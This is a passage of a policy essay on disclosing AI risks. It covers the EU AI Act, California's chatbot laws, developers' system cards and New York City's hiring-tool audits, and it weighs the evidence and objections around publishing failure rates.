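"When appropriate" lets the provider decide whether a group's results matter, and a provider that never measured them may easily decide that they don't. The instructions go to the deployer, so Article 13 gives a rejected job applicant no right to see them. Article 13 also doesn't require a statement of residual risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act would have required providers to tell the "user" (then the term for the deployer) about residual risks, but legislators dropped that sentence. A provider can therefore list the foreseeable risks without saying how much of each remains after its safeguards. These rules take effect on the same dates as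 Article 9.

NIST's 2023 framework recommends that organisations document the residual risks to those who acquire a system and to its end users, partly because writing the risks down makes a provider think them through. But the framework sets no format, and a company could arguably follow this advice by writing a document that it never shares.

### California's reporting duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Operators must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online.

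A count of referrals can't show whether a protocol works. Suppose two operators each report 9,000 referrals, but users disclosed suicidal thoughts 10,000 times to one operator's chatbot and 30,000 times to the other's. The first operator responded to 90% of disclosures and the second to 30%. Neither can add the number of disclosures or a breakdown by age to its report, because the law limits the report to the listed items.

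Legislators had considered requiring more useful figures. According to *SB 243*, the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, operators would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Dividing the referral count by the number of detections would give a response rate, though only for disclosures the operator noticed.

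A further law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, concerns children. It bears Adam Raine's name and has OpenAI's support, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets these dates for operators that admit children:

| From or by | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and publish a child safety policy |
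| 1 January 2028 | Test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features |
| 1 January 2029 | Have an independent auditor complete a first audit, then repeat it every two years |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits also become compulsory for operators with yearly revenue under $500 million |

The risk assessment must summarise test results for each kind of harm the law covers, but the operator doesn't have to publish it. Parents will get a "high-level" description of the safeguards and, later, a high-level summary of the audit. The state's attorney general will get a fuller summary but can request the audit report itself only for cause, and must keep it confidential. The law's stated reason is to protect companies' proprietary information.

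An earlier draft would have served researchers and the public better than the enacted law, which lacks three of the draft's provisions. The draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analysed in July, required operators to assess how risks differ between age groups, provided for a yearly public report on the audits, and gave qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data.

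### What developers publish

Developers already publish some figures of their own. OpenAI puts results for teenagers in its system cards, while Anthropic and Slingshot have published figures on vulnerable users in research papers. The documents answer different questions:

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (August 2026) | Anthropic, Claude (December 2025 data) | Slingshot, Ash (September and December 2025 data) |
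|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document | System card | Research paper | Research paper |
| Results for a group | Under-18s, in six categories | Users who show signs of vulnerability | Users who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-injury |
| Live rate | Only whether bad responses increased | Yes, with intervals | Yes, with an upper bound |
| Number of cases | Not given for the under-18 tests | 1.5 million conversations | 20,000 conversations |
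| Comparison over time | Earlier models on the same tests | Only in users' feedback | Two batches, with different thresholds |
| Remaining risk | No failure rate for teenagers | Share of conversations with signs of actual harm | Share of conversations with a missed referral |

The two papers come closer to a usable disclosure because they count real conversations and give enough detail for readers to check the rates. But each covers a past period, and a parent deciding today needs figures for the current model. OpenAI publishes its card with the model and includes results for teenagers, but the card contains no rate that a parent or regulator could use.

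Scores from different cards can also disagree about the same model. OpenAI tested the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 for a card dated 27 October, and OpenAI reported scores for both again in the GPT-5.1 card of 12 November:

| Version and category | October card | November card |
|---|---|---|
| August version, emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 |
| August version, self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.893 |
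| October version, self-harm intent | 0.933 | 0.893 |

The newer version did better than the older one on self-harm intent in the October card, but the two were level in the November card. Between the two cards, the August version's failures on emotional reliance fell from 49% to 31% of cases, although the model was the same. OpenAI had warned that its tests for emotional reliance were new and might change.

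Retesting older models each time, as OpenAI did here, allows a fair comparison within one card. To follow a group's risk over several years, a developer would also have to keep one set of test cases unchanged and out of its training data.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City has had a disclosure law for hiring software since July 2023. The City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the audit online. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

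The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The city's rules illustrate it with 2,571 applicants, whom the auditor divides by sex, race and ethnicity into 14 groups. Four of the groups are:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
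| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Of the 14 groups, only Native American women have a ratio below the federal guideline of 0.8. They make up less than 2% of the applicants, and the rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that small. The summary must still give the group's selection rate. There is a statistical excuse for omitting the ratio, since selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised it to 0.90. Reporting the ratio with an interval around it would have disclosed the result and shown how uncertain it was.

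For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half their applicants, so this comparison can understate the gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 550 men and 450 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the top tenth of applicants contains about 122 men and 78 women, a ratio of 0.64. An employer that interviews only the top tenth can still publish the 0.82 figure.

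The law sets no minimum ratio, so it would allow an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3, though discrimination law might not. The law also leaves out age and disability.

Few employers have published an audit. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% reportedly use software to track applicants. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether any of these conditions apply. In an earlier study, Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or exempt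 from it.

The published audits are often poor evidence. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them, but some low ratios will occur by chance when an audit splits applicants into many small groups. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the definition. Some auditors tested tools with randomly generated scores, which are not evidence about real applicants.

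Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the city's example, this information was missing for 250 people. The reported ratio for Black applicants of both sexes is 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 had the tool rejected them all and 1.27 had it selected them all. In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex.

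In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

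The department waited for complaints, but job applicants often don't know that AI has screened them, as the comptroller's office pointed out in a newsletter that 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. An employer that breaks the notice rule is therefore less likely to face a complaint. Fines can reach $1,500 for each day of use, but they don't deter employers if the city doesn't look for violations.

The department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive with a standard format, which would also stop employers from overwriting old audits with new ones. An archive would not establish which employers are exempt, so the city could also require every employer that uses screening software to file either an audit or a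 signed explanation of why it needs none.

### Evidence that disclosure changes behaviour

New York's audits don't show whether hiring became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 reports from 2023 with a follow-up from 2024, and they often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed between the two.

The best evidence from AI comes from face analysis. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies that *Gender Shades* had named. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. This wasn't an experiment, and the named companies might have improved anyway, but they improved most for the group where *Gender Shades* had found the largest errors.

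Evidence on disclosure from other fields is less encouraging. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie credited the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader traced the apparent fall to an earlier salmonella outbreak and found no clear effect of the grades.

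Disclosure can also harm vulnerable people. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates from heart surgery, providers shifted operations towards healthier patients, and outcomes for sicker ones got worse, according to *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003). A chatbot company that had to publish its failure rate for depressed users could similarly improve the figure by turning away the most depressed. It should therefore also have to publish how many people it turns away.

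### Objections to disclosure

Company lawyers have reason to resist disclosure because a published failure rate is evidence that the company knew of the danger. But withholding failure rates is also legally risky. Plaintiffs can often obtain internal test results through discovery, and the eight states suing OpenAI accuse it mainly of describing harmful products as safe, which is harder to allege against a company that has published its failure rates. Some companies will still decide they are better off withholding their rates, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory, so that a candid company isn't the only one with damaging figures in public.

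Publishing a weakness can also help people exploit it. If a developer reveals that its filter catches only 28% of hateful messages in romanised Hindi, abusers learn which script to use. To reduce this risk, the developer can publish the rate without the examples that got through, and delay publication for a fixed period while it repairs the filter. If it disclosed nothing, determined abusers would probably still find the gap by trial and error, but the people who rely on the filter would not learn of it. The concern hardly applies when a system fails to refer users in crisis to help, because nobody gains by exploiting that failure.

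False reassurance is a more serious problem, because it has already happened. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that presented its audit as ensuring its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. News reports can mislead in the same way. Lecher writes that California's new law will require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But in the text GovBuddy reproduces, an operator that sees a credible and imminent threat may instead give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. A parent who relied on the news report might expect an alert and not get one. Regulators could require companies to state, next to each result, what they didn't test, and forbid them from saying that a product "passed" when the law sets no pass mark.

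A published failure rate can stigmatise the group it describes. If an employer learns that a speech recogniser often mishears a dialect, it might avoid applicants who speak that dialect, when it ought to replace the recogniser. The developer can help prevent this by describing the failure as the product's fault, as in "the recogniser misses twice as many words in this dialect". It can also consult members of the group before publishing, and combine data from several periods when a group is so small that the figures might identify someone. If the developer withheld the rate, the group would still experience the errors, and its members would find it harder to choose a better product or demand a repair.

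Warnings can shift responsibility to the people they are supposed to protect. California requires operators to tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The warning doesn't say which minors or what might happen to them, so it gives parents little to act on, though an operator can still cite it after a child is harmed. Article 9 of the AI Act limits this shift for high-risk systems by requiring feasible design changes first.

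An assessor should test a warning like any other safeguard before counting it as reducing risk. If 40% of parents see a warning, half of those understand it, and a quarter of those who understand it change what their child does, it affects 5% of families.
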